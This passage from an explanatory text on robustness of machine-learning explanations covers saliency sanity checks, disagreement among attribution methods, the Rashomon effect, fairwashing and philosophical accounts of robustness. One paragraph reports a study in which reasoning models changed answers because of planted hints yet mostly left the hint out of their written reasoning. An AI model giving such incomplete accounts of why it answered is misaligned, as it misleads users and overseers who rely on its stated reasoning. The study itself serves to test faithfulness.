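In the experiments so far, changing the input also changed the network's computations, so a changed explanation could be correct. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ruled this out with two networks that compute the same thing. One takes pictures of digits in which black is 0 and white is 1. The other takes the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black is −1 and white is 0. To compensate, the researchers changed each first-layer bias from b to b − w·m, where w is the neuron's weights and m is the shift. From the first layer's output on, the two networks compute identical values, and both classify 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly.

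A single neuron with two input pixels, weights 2 and 1, and bias 0 can illustrate the problem. For a picture with a white pixel and a black one, (1, 0), its output is 2·1 + 1·0 = 2. In the shifted coding, which subtracts 1 from each pixel, the same picture is (0, −1) and the bias is 3, so the output is still 2·0 + 1·(−1) + 3 = 2. A method called gradient times input multiplies each pixel by its gradient. It yields (2, 0) in the original coding and (0, −1) in the shifted one. The white pixel's score falls to zero and the black pixel's becomes negative, although the neuron's output is unchanged for every picture.

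Plain gradients and Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, each gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. The result for integrated gradients depended on the reference image. The maps were identical when every pixel of the reference had the lowest value in the data, but different when every pixel was zero. Kindermans and colleagues then used a shift that varied from pixel to pixel in a pattern of checkered boxes. Integrated gradients failed with every reference they tried, and the boxes appeared in the maps. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from how the data vary, passed both tests.

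Some of this instability arises because the user hasn't decided what to compare the image with. Multiplying by the input amounts to comparing the image with an input of zeros, which is all black in one coding and all white in the other. The white pixel makes the difference when the reference is black, and the black pixel does when it is white, so both attributions are correct for their own comparison. The finding of Kindermans and colleagues still holds for these methods, but a fairly simple remedy is to publish the reference image with every attribution map.

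### Randomizing the network

Stability alone doesn't make an explanation method good, since a method that produced the same map for every network would be perfectly stable but useless. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and drew a new map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change.

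They ran the test on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks that classify images of digits and clothes. One of their measures was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They computed it for both the signed attributions and their absolute values.

| Method | Map after the weights became random | Result |
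|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Passed |
| GradCAM | Changed | Passed |
| Guided BackProp | Stayed almost the same | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Stayed almost the same | Failed |
| Gradient times input | Looked similar, but the signs changed | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the signs changed | Mixed |

GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer and gives a coarse map of the important regions. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the one from Guided BackProp, so it isn't surprising that both guided methods failed.

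In the mixed cases, a person could still make out the shape of a bird in the map after several blocks of the network had become random. The correlation computed without signs also stayed high, but with signs it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The shape remains visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the input. In an image of a digit, for example, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is zero and the outline of the digit appears whatever the weights are.

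Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training pictures with over 95 per cent accuracy but could only guess on new ones. The Guided BackProp maps still marked most of the digit in the picture as relevant. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. The Guided BackProp maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. A doctor may find such a map convincing because it traces the organs neatly.

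Some later papers make the result sound worse than it was. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) correctly reports that only two of the methods fully passed, but a reader could easily conclude that all the others failed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes a large number of methods as seemingly unaffected by the weights, but only Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed outright. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the narrower reading. In its tests, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified during backpropagation, including DeepLIFT, responded to random weights.

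A saliency map can also stay nearly the same when the class changes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two nearly identical maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". This single example doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't prove that either map is wrong, because the pixels of the dog's face may affect both scores. But someone who sees only the husky map may take it as evidence that the network recognised the dog for good reasons, when there is an equally good map for the flute and neither map shows how the network uses the pixels it highlights.

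### Criticism of the randomization test

A saliency map may stay the same when the network's weights are randomized because the method is insensitive to the network, or because the picture contains only one thing worth highlighting. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original test can't distinguish between these two causes. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to it. The maps for the random and the trained network will then look alike with any method.

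Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to use only part of the picture. In one task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a particular group of five classes, in this case the espresso. A correct map should highlight the espresso and leave the baboon dark. Guided BackProp and the plain gradient both produced such maps for the trained network, while the maps for a random network highlighted both objects. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but here they knew what a correct map should look like.

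This refutes the claim that Guided BackProp is independent of the model, since one task on which its output depends on the model is a counterexample. The original observation still holds for ordinary photographs with one object in the middle. The result also shows, as Yona and Greenfeld note, that the test is weaker than it seemed. Both methods pass on the new tasks, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

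Binder and colleagues found a problem with one of the similarity measures. Structural similarity, which Adebayo and colleagues also used, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is negligible. Two maps with a covariance of 0.5 then score 0.5, and two maps of unrelated random dots score 0. Because the test rewards a low score, random dots would beat every real method. Gradient maps are noisy, which may account for part of their success.

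Binder and colleagues also object that a faithful map should stay partly the same when researchers randomize only the upper layers, because the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should be dark in the maps from before and after randomization. Some networks also contain skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer in such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a large change in the map would have been misleading.

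They also compared the methods in an occlusion test, blurring the regions that a map marks as important and recording how the network's output changed. Guided BackProp did better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The results can be reconciled, because in most photographs what matters is the object in the middle, so a map that traces its edges will do well in an occlusion test even if it depends little on the particular network. Such a map would be less useful for finding a fault, because a faulty network may rely on something other than the object, such as the letters on an X-ray.

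Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image classifier, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes the version with shuffled labels. Both groups of critics accept the test's premise that a map that doesn't depend on the model can't explain it, but they object to rejecting a method because of one task and to ranking methods by their scores.

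### Different methods on the same output

A researcher can also keep the input and the model fixed and change the explanation method. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) did this for language with two networks: a BiLSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small version of the transformer design behind today's language models. The networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, or judged how two sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two methods that approximate SHAP each ranked the words of a text by importance, for 500 texts from each of five datasets.

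Kendall's τ measured how closely the methods' rankings of words agreed. It is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The average was 0.27 overall, 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. A τ of 0.11 means that two methods order about 55 per cent of pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Agreement depended heavily on the network. On one set of film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a τ of 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

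These averages exaggerate the disagreement if most of the words are unimportant. For example, only three words might matter in a review of 20. If two methods rank these three first, in the same order, but rank the other 17 at random, they agree on the 54 pairs of words that include at least one important word, and on about half of the remaining 136. This gives a τ of 54/190, or 0.28, which is about the overall average in the experiment. Neely and colleagues observe that people would not know how to rank most words in a review either. They conclude that low agreement doesn't show that any of the methods is bad, and advise researchers to stop grading a new method by its agreement with older ones.

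A measure that considers only the most important features avoids this problem and is closer to what users look at. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They typically looked at the top five to ten features. Most said that methods disagreed if they gave different top features (21 people), gave opposite signs to a feature (19) or put the top features in a different order (18). Almost all (24) thought that the importance scores from different methods were not comparable.

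Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both. If one method lists income, debts and age, and another lists debts, income and employment, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. They applied the measures to six explanation methods, four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across kinds of model and data.

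Some of this disagreement is harmless. For the loan applicant in the opening section, LIME gave debts the larger effect, while SHAP gave income the larger share. Both can be correct, because LIME estimates how another 1,000 euros of debt or income would change the model's output, while SHAP divides the difference between her output and the average applicant's among the features. Income gets more of that difference if hers is unusually low. An applicant needs something like LIME's estimate to know what to change, and SHAP's breakdown to know what set her apart.

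The users whom Krishna and colleagues studied seldom reasoned in this way. The researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The samples are small and habits may have changed since 2022, but a user who always trusts a favourite method gains nothing from running a second one.

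*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much they agree. This makes the explanations more consistent by changing the model, but it doesn't necessarily make either method more faithful.

### Features, circuits and stated reasoning

Since about 2023, much research on explanation has moved from scoring inputs to studying the inside of language models. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a long list of features. Researchers then interpret each feature, for example by collecting the texts that activate it. If the features were the model's own units of computation, a second autoencoder should find the same ones.

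Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. With about 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features recurred under a different seed. An older type of autoencoder was more stable than the then-standard type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the model's activity, not a complete list of what the model uses. The low overlap means that a feature's absence from one list is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The 70 per cent that didn't recur need not be spurious, since each autoencoder may have found a different part of a longer list.

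Other researchers look for circuits, small parts of a network that they hold responsible for a particular behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat a circuit as an estimate that, like a poll result, can vary from sample to sample. To measure this variation, they repeated a leading method for finding circuits with new samples of inputs, paraphrased prompts, different settings and added noise. The circuits varied considerably in structure and depended heavily on the settings. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report this variation.

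Language models can also write out reasoning before they answer, and many users read this text as an explanation of the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. Among the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

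The experiment resembles the randomization test, because the researchers changed what drove the answer and checked whether the explanation changed too. Its advantage is that they knew one cause of the answer, because they had added it themselves. Omitting the hint doesn't make the rest of the written reasoning false, but users don't learn the fact they would most want to know. The percentages describe two models from early 2025 and may not hold for newer ones, but the developers of newer models can repeat the test with the same kind of hint.

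## Agreement among explanations as evidence

How much the disagreement in these experiments matters depends on how strong the evidence from agreement would have been. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that explanations need to be robust to the extent that we want them to reveal real patterns in the world. An explanation is robust in this sense if researchers can reach it in several ways that are at least partly independent.

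### Four things to explain

People who disagree about what makes a good explanation may want different things explained. Hancox-Li lists four possibilities:

1. How the model produces outputs for inputs close to a given one. LIME approximates this.
2. How the model turns inputs into outputs in general.
3. Why a particular input led to a particular output, and which changes to the input would have led to another. Counterfactual explanations state this.
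4. How the model captures real patterns, meaning regularities in the data that also exist in the world.

Suppose a bank's whole model is a simple formula that raises the risk for debts and lowers it for income. The formula is a complete explanation of that model, and it is still correct if another bank has an equally accurate model that ignores debts.

For an economist who wants to know whether debts lead people to default, however, the second model is a reason for doubt, because it predicts defaults equally well without using debts. She needs explanations that agree across models as well as across methods. When a network is opaque, agreement between methods can also help to check claims about that one network, and Schuster and Boge build a criterion on this idea. But only the fourth aim gives a reason to consider other models too.

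Hancox-Li applies the same reasoning to small changes in the input. Nobody measures income with perfect precision. If an error of 100 euros can change the main reason for a refusal from income to debts, the stated reason may be a product of the error. We also expect similar events in the world to have similar explanations, except in chaotic systems.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggested that an engineer who only wants to find faults in a model may not need stable explanations. Hancox-Li thinks this depends on what the engineer does next. To check that the program implements its mathematics correctly, she needs only an accurate account of that program. But if she wants to improve the predictions, she has to decide which data to collect and which features to combine, and a pattern that exists only in the current model is a poor guide to those decisions.

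Hancox-Li argues that machine learning models can reveal something real even if they predict outcomes without describing their causes. Few events come about through a process that looks like a decision tree, but a decision tree can show that two features interact, and scientists can then investigate why.

### When methods make the same mistake

One argument for trusting agreement comes from Wimsatt, who calculates the chance that independent methods all fail by multiplying their separate chances of failing. Suppose three explanation methods are each wrong 30 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bank's network treats a higher income as lowering the risk. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, of cases.

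Now suppose that the methods share a flaw that makes all three wrong in 10 per cent of cases. In the other 90 per cent, each errs independently with a probability of 2/9. Each method is still wrong 30 per cent of the time, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.3, so testing the methods one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference. But the probability that all three are wrong is now

0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)³ ≈ 0.11,

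which is four times as high.

Even these figures make agreement look safer than it is, because they give the chance, before any method is run, that all three will be wrong. A researcher who already has three matching answers needs to know how often matching answers are wrong. The methods match when they are all right or all wrong, so she has to divide the chance that all are wrong by the chance that they match.

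| | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One method is wrong | 30% | 30% |
| All three are wrong | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| All three are right | 34.3% | 42.3% |
| All three match | 37.0% | 53.3% |
| Matching answers are wrong | 7.3% | 20.6% |

The shared flaw makes agreement more common but less reliable, so frequent agreement among methods may be a symptom of the flaw. The chance that ten independent methods are all wrong is less than one in 100,000, but with the shared flaw that chance never falls below 10 per cent, however many methods are added.

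### Orzack and Sober's objection

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober questioned whether agreement among models is evidence. They took Levins to be proposing a way to confirm claims without observation. As Weisberg recounts in *Robustness Analysis*, they distinguished three situations: a theorist may know that at least one model is true, know that all are false, or know neither. If at least one model is true and all of them imply a result, the result must be true. In the other two situations, they argued, agreement is no evidence, because models with false assumptions can all imply the same false conclusion.

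Explanations of networks are usually in the second situation, because any explanation short enough to be useful is only approximately true.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that a false model can have a true part. Let C stand for the assumptions that all the models share, and V₁, V₂ and so on for the simplifications that differ between them. Suppose C implies the result when combined with any one of the Vs. If the Vs cover every possibility, C implies the result on its own. If they cover only a wide range of possibilities, we can be fairly confident that it does.

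The main example in *Robustness Analysis* is a pesticide that kills both predators and their prey. In the simplest model of the two populations, the average number of predators per prey animal is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so there are fewer predators per prey animal. For example, if b is 0.1, r falls from 1 to 0.8, and m rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the number of prey animals per predator rises from five to about nine. A more realistic model also limits the prey to a maximum number K. If a is the rate at which predators capture prey, the ratio of predators to prey becomes r(abK − m)/(aKm), and the pesticide still lowers it.

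We can apply this reply to fifty networks that have different designs (the Vs) but learned from the same chest X-rays (part of C). If explanations of all fifty highlight the letters at the edge of the image, researchers can conclude that almost any network trained on these images will learn to use the letters, but not that the letters have anything to do with the disease. More generally, Levins says that agreement strongly supports the result itself only if we also have reason to believe C.

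Hancox-Li considers Orzack and Sober's objection less of a worry for machine learning, because its models are built from empirical data. This answers the complaint that agreement among models isn't based on observation. But if the networks all learned from the same data, an error in that data affects all of them.

Bycroft (2010) argues in *Going Outside the Model* that Orzack and Sober's real concern was this lack of independence, and that neither Levins nor Weisberg properly addressed it. Levins's method requires the models to share an assumption, so they cannot be fully independent. Later philosophers have tried to define a weaker kind of independence. Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that no such definition can justify treating agreement among models as evidence in most cases, and perhaps not in any. Even *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, which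 defends the value of robustness, concedes that a result can be false when every model in a set implies it.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, gives up the search for independence. His main example is the motion that the botanist Robert Brown noticed in 1827 when he looked through a microscope at pollen suspended in water. Brown first thought the motion was peculiar to the plant he was studying, whose pollen was unusually large and cylindrical, but he then saw it with pollen from other plants and finally with powdered minerals.

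These experiments were far from independent, since they used similar equipment and the same fluid. Anyone who learned that one was misleading should have trusted the others less. They were still good evidence, because each ruled out a rival explanation of the earlier results. Tests with other pollen showed that the shape of the first plant's grains didn't cause the motion, and tests with minerals showed that the motion didn't come from a force found only in living things. Physicists eventually explained the motion by the movement of molecules in the fluid.

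Schupbach turns this into a general test. Suppose several methods have given the same result, and a hypothesis H and a rival would each explain the agreement. Getting the same result from a further method supports H if that result was very likely under H and very unlikely under the rival.

We can apply the test to explanations from LIME and SHAP. Let H be the hypothesis that the bank's network treats a higher income as lowering the risk. (The hypothesis that income matters more than debts would not suit this test, because the two methods can disagree about it even when both are correct.) For the applicant in the opening section, LIME's formula supports H, and so does SHAP, which attributes part of her high score to her low income. How much SHAP's agreement adds to the support for H depends on which rival explanation of LIME's result we are worried about.

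| Rival explanation of LIME's result | Would SHAP probably expose it? | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| LIME happened to generate unrepresentative copies of the applicant | Yes | Run LIME again with more copies |
| The linear formula fits the network badly around this applicant | Yes | Compare the formula's scores with the network's |
| The network behaves oddly for unrealistic applicants | No | Compare real applicants who differ mainly in income |

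SHAP is not a reliable way to expose the third rival, because both LIME and SHAP run the network on invented applicants. LIME alters the applicant's data at random, and SHAP, as usually implemented, fills in missing features with values from other applicants. Either method can produce someone with an income of 12,000 euros and a mortgage of 900,000. The network was not trained on anyone like this, so its scores for such applicants may have little to do with how it scores real ones.

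Some numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that after seeing LIME's result a researcher gives H a probability of 50 per cent, the third rival 30 per cent, and all other possibilities together 20 per cent. Suppose also that a further method is certain to agree if H is true and has an even chance of agreeing under the other possibilities. If SHAP would also be certain to agree under the third rival, its agreement raises the probability of H to only

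0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) ≈ 56 per cent.

If the third rival were true, a comparison of real applicants would not give the same result as LIME. If the comparison does agree with LIME, the third rival's 0.3 drops out of the sum and the probability of H rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent.

Gradient methods can partly serve the same purpose. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin 2022) compares LIME and SHAP with SmoothGrad. When SmoothGrad adds little noise, its altered copies of the input stay close to the real applicant, so the researcher would learn more about the third rival from SmoothGrad's agreement than from SHAP's.

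In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts that Schupbach's test fits experiments like Brown's but doubts that it fits most comparisons of models. If several models of an epidemic predict that a measure will end it, the fact that the measure would work explains their predictions only when combined with the claim that the models are adequate for the question, and not merely by luck. Harris argues that the test can't be applied when the models make incompatible assumptions about the epidemic.

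This objection matters less for explanations of a single network. The network is then the object under study, like Brown's pollen, and SHAP and LIME are the instruments. If both instruments work properly, the way the network treats income can explain both results. The objection matters more when the hypothesis is about the world, because networks trained on the same bank records can all reproduce the same mistake in those records.

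### The Rashomon effect

Models trained on the same data often disagree. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many models can be about equally accurate yet differ greatly in their internal structure, so that each suggests a different explanation of the same predictions. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

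Hancox-Li illustrates it with a study by Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin. They used data on reoffending associated with COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Dong and Rudin examined the whole set of models that predicted reoffending almost equally well. In models where race was more important, criminal history was less important. Someone who saw only one of these models might conclude that race hardly matters for predicting reoffending, or that it is important, depending on which model they saw.

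A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that two features, a and b, are each either 0 or 1 and have the same value for everyone in the data. Then every model of the form

risk = w·a + (1 − w)·b

makes the same predictions for these people, whichever w between 0 and 1 the developers choose. With w at 0.9, a seems to be nearly all that matters, and with w at 0.1, b does. In real data the features overlap only partly, so the models are almost equally accurate instead of exactly so. The choice of w makes a difference as soon as the model meets a person for whom a is 1 and b is 0. One model gives this person a risk of 0.9 and the other gives 0.1.

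Hancox-Li argues that the Rashomon effect shows a lack of objectivity. If equally good models support different explanations, it is misleading to present one of those explanations as the explanation of the pattern in the data. Rudin considers the variety useful because, when many models are equally accurate, an expert can ask for one that people can understand, or one in which a higher income never raises the predicted risk.

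Both can be right, because they answer different questions. A bank has to choose some model, and it benefits from having several good ones to choose from. An economist who wants to know what the data show about defaults can't find out by choosing one model. She can instead report how important each feature is across the whole set of good models, which Hancox-Li also recommends. Sometimes this reveals a claim that holds in every good model. In the simple case above, neither "a matters" nor "b matters" holds in all of them, but "a or b matters" does, since the two weights always add up to 1.

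### Choosing the explanation that looks best

The freedom to choose among models also creates what Hancox-Li calls a moral hazard. A company knows that customers and regulators will accept some explanations more readily than others, so it can pick a model in which race and gender seem unimportant, even if they seem important in many equally accurate models. Experts can exclude models that conflict with what they know, but when many features are causally connected, several models usually remain for the company to choose from.

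Experiments show that choosing which explanation to present can make an opaque model look fairer. Aïvodji and colleagues started with an unfair model, generated many short lists of rules that approximated it, and selected the lists that looked fairer, a practice known as fairwashing. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how people react to it, using a model that predicted whether to release defendants on bail. Their participants thought that the model shouldn't consider race or gender. The researchers produced several explanations of the model, all about equally faithful to its predictions, and participants found the ones that left out race and gender much more acceptable.

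Those explanations concealed something about the model in use, but a company that chooses a simple model with a low weight on race and publishes its actual formula does not. Its choice may even be an improvement. Hancox-Li argues that the explanation can still mislead. Someone refused a loan is likely to hear it as a justification, and will assume that it reflects how people with such finances really behave. They may also not realise that other features, such as address and occupation, can together stand in for race. A data scientist would make neither mistake, so the explanation may be adequate for data scientists even if it misleads applicants.

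Giving people several explanations may not reassure them. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a tool that let participants explore different explanations, and most didn't trust it. Their distrust may be reasonable, since learning that one explanation was picked from many is a good reason to trust it less. Requiring explanations to agree wouldn't be enough either, because a company could look for three methods that happen to give the answer it wants. Somebody else would have to choose the methods and the models, or the company would have to commit to them before seeing the results. Hancox-Li similarly wants companies to account for how they developed a model as well as for the model itself.

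### Counterfactual explanations after retraining

A counterfactual explanation can stop holding when the bank retrains its model, even though it belongs to the third kind in Hancox-Li's list and so seems to need no support from other models.

The loan applicant had learned that owing 11,000 euros less would bring her risk below the bank's limit of 0.50. Suppose the retrained model gives more weight to missed payments and adds only 0.02 for each 1,000 euros of debt, instead of 0.03. It may be as accurate as the old model, and may still have given her a risk of 0.80 before she paid anything back. After she pays off the 11,000 euros, her risk under the new model is 0.80 − 0.22 = 0.58, and the bank refuses her again.

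Methods that look for the smallest sufficient change are especially prone to this, because they stop just past the point where the decision changes. If the bank had told her to pay off 16,000 euros, her risk would have been 0.32 under the old model and 0.48 under the new one, so she would have got the loan either way. This safer advice would have cost her another 5,000 euros, unnecessarily if the bank had kept the old model.

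Researchers have linked the stability of explanations under retraining to how much the data have changed, how sharply the model's output curves, and weight decay, a training setting that keeps the parameters small. Developers can influence the last two, but they can't control how the economy or the bank's customers will change.

The applicant therefore has a reason, unrelated to real patterns, to want agreement across models. She needs to know whether the next model will still approve her, not whether debts lead people to default. The bank could solve her problem without a robust explanation by promising to lend her the money if she follows its advice within six months, whatever score the new model gives her.

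## Two criteria for a robust explanation

A hospital can check a network's diagnosis against what later turns out to be wrong with the patient, but it usually cannot check an explanation of that diagnosis, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem. In response, they propose two consistency criteria, which they regard as necessary for trusting an explanation but not as proof that it is correct.

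### Explanations without an answer key

Experts can't simply supply the missing answers. A doctor can say which part of an X-ray she would look at, but the network may use a different part. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also warns that such human judgements can be highly biased.

Researchers can also construct artificial data for which they know the correct explanation, but which explanation is correct depends on what it is meant to explain. Suppose one sensor reading, x₁, is a signal plus noise, and another, x₂, is the noise alone. A network learns to recover the signal by computing x₁ − x₂. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it carries no information about the signal on its own, but the network needs it to remove the noise. A correct explanation therefore gives x₂ a large weight if it is meant to explain the network,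 but no weight if it is meant to show which sensor readings are related to the signal.

Benchmarks often don't help either, because they favour their designers' own methods. Schuster and Boge quote a complaint by Freiesleben and König that inventors of explanation methods define a property that their own method optimises, and then rank other methods by it.

### Agreement between methods

Explanatory robustness (ER) is Schuster and Boge's criterion for comparing several methods. Methods with the same goal should give the same explanation of the same case and different explanations of clearly different cases.

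A case z is an input together with the model's output for it. Let X(z) and X̂(z) be two methods' explanations of z, and let d measure the distance between explanations. One method may produce a list of numbers and the other a heat map, so a function φ converts the second explanation into the form of the first. In slightly simplified notation, ER requires

d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε (ER-1)

and, for two cases z₁ and z₂,

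if d′(z₁, z₂) > γ, then d(X(z₁), φ(X̂(z₂))) > ε₂ (ER-2).

Here d′ measures how different the cases are, and the context determines ε, γ and ε₂.

Suppose SHAP divides the total effect on a poor applicant's score into 0.6 for income, 0.3 for debts and 0.1 for age. LIME's results, converted into shares, are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If d is the sum of the absolute differences, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. This is within a tolerance of 0.25, so the two methods agree by that standard.

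A rich applicant without debts then applies, and LIME gives her 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1. This is only 0.1 away from SHAP's explanation of the poor applicant, which is closer than LIME's explanation of the poor applicant is. The original agreement between LIME and SHAP is therefore suspect, because LIME might have produced a similar explanation for anybody.

These are the local versions of ER. The global versions compare explanations of whole models, f and f′, and replace d′ with a measure D of how different the models are. Schuster and Boge suggest that D could usually compare the probabilities that the models assign to the possible answers. They also stress that the methods must share a goal. For example, a global SHAP explanation of the bank's model and a LIME explanation of one refusal may differ without either being wrong.

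### Consistency within a method

Two methods can agree by luck or because both are faulty. Schuster and Boge therefore add explanation method robustness (EMR), a criterion for each method on its own:

if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ (EMR-1)

if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′ (EMR-2).

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and clearly different cases should get different ones. The ε here can differ from the one in ER-1. The global versions again compare models instead of cases.

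They propose testing every method for EMR before comparing the methods' explanations. In the loan example, this order would have saved some work. LIME's explanations of the two applicants differ by only 0.1, so testing LIME alone would have indicated a problem before anyone ran SHAP.

If the thresholds are strict enough, ER-2 follows from the other conditions. Suppose SHAP's explanations of clearly different applicants always differ by more than 0.6, and SHAP's and LIME's explanations of the same applicant always differ by at most 0.25. Then LIME's explanation of the rich applicant must differ from SHAP's explanation of the poor one by more than 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. ER-2 is therefore most useful when nobody has tested the methods separately, or when the thresholds are too loose to guarantee it.

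### Why explanations also have to differ

The idea behind ER-2 and EMR-2 comes from psychology, although Schuster and Boge place it in biological modelling. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a test of differences between people needs discriminant validity as well as agreement with other measures of the same trait. Discriminant validity means that the test's results don't correlate too highly with measures of something else. Suppose pupils' anxiety scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.6 with their parents' ratings of their anxiety, but at 0.8 with their punctuality scores on the same questionnaire. Despite the agreement with parents, the anxiety scores may partly reflect something else, such as some pupils' tendency to agree with every statement.

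Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, applied this requirement to physics and distinguished two ways agreement can mislead. In spurious convergence, one instrument would probably have given the matching result even if it were false. If a particle detector is so noisy that it produces a signal half the time when no particle is there, its signal does nothing to support another detector's. In a failure of independence, the instruments share a weakness. Two detectors that work on different principles may sit behind the same shielding, so stray particles that get through it set off both. Physicists can expose either problem by removing the particles they are looking for and checking whether the detectors still agree.

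In Staley's main case, the CDF collaboration at the Fermilab accelerator announced evidence for the top quark in 1994. A top quark nearly always decays into a W boson and a bottom quark. One of CDF's algorithms for finding bottom quarks had picked out six collisions, and at least one of two other algorithms had picked out five of the same six. To assess this agreement, the physicists examined a control sample in which they could measure how often the main algorithm was mistaken. The other two algorithms repeated only about 20 per cent of its mistakes, whereas in simulated top quark decays they confirmed about 75 per cent of its choices.

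Assuming the six collisions are independent, these rates imply that agreement on at least five of six would occur about once in 600 times if all six were mistakes, but slightly more than half the time if they were real. If the other algorithms had also repeated 75 per cent of the mistakes, their agreement would have been no evidence that the collisions were real.

Karaca (2018), in *Two Senses of Experimental Robustness*, distinguishes the robustness of results from that of procedures. A result is robust if independent means of detection lead to it, and a procedure is robust if it still serves its purpose when its inputs vary. The ATLAS experiment, for example, can store data from only a tiny fraction of its collisions, so it needs rules for which ones to keep. If the rules kept only collisions with energetic electrons, every later analysis would miss Higgs bosons that decay into two photons,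 and the analyses might agree that there were no such decays.

Karaca therefore treats robust procedures as a precondition for robust results, much as Schuster and Boge want EMR before ER. But robust procedures aren't sufficient. In a 1967 experiment, physicists calculated the rate of a rare kaon decay in two ways and got about 2.0 and 2.2 in 100,000. They also showed that the results were stable when they varied their selection rules. But they didn't check how far the two methods were correlated, so in Karaca's view they claimed robustness without proving it.

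CDF's physicists could tell which choices in the control sample were mistakes, an advantage that most users of explanation methods lack. Someone who applies ER-2 or EMR-2 knows only that two cases are different, and has to assume that their correct explanations differ too.

### What the conditions catch

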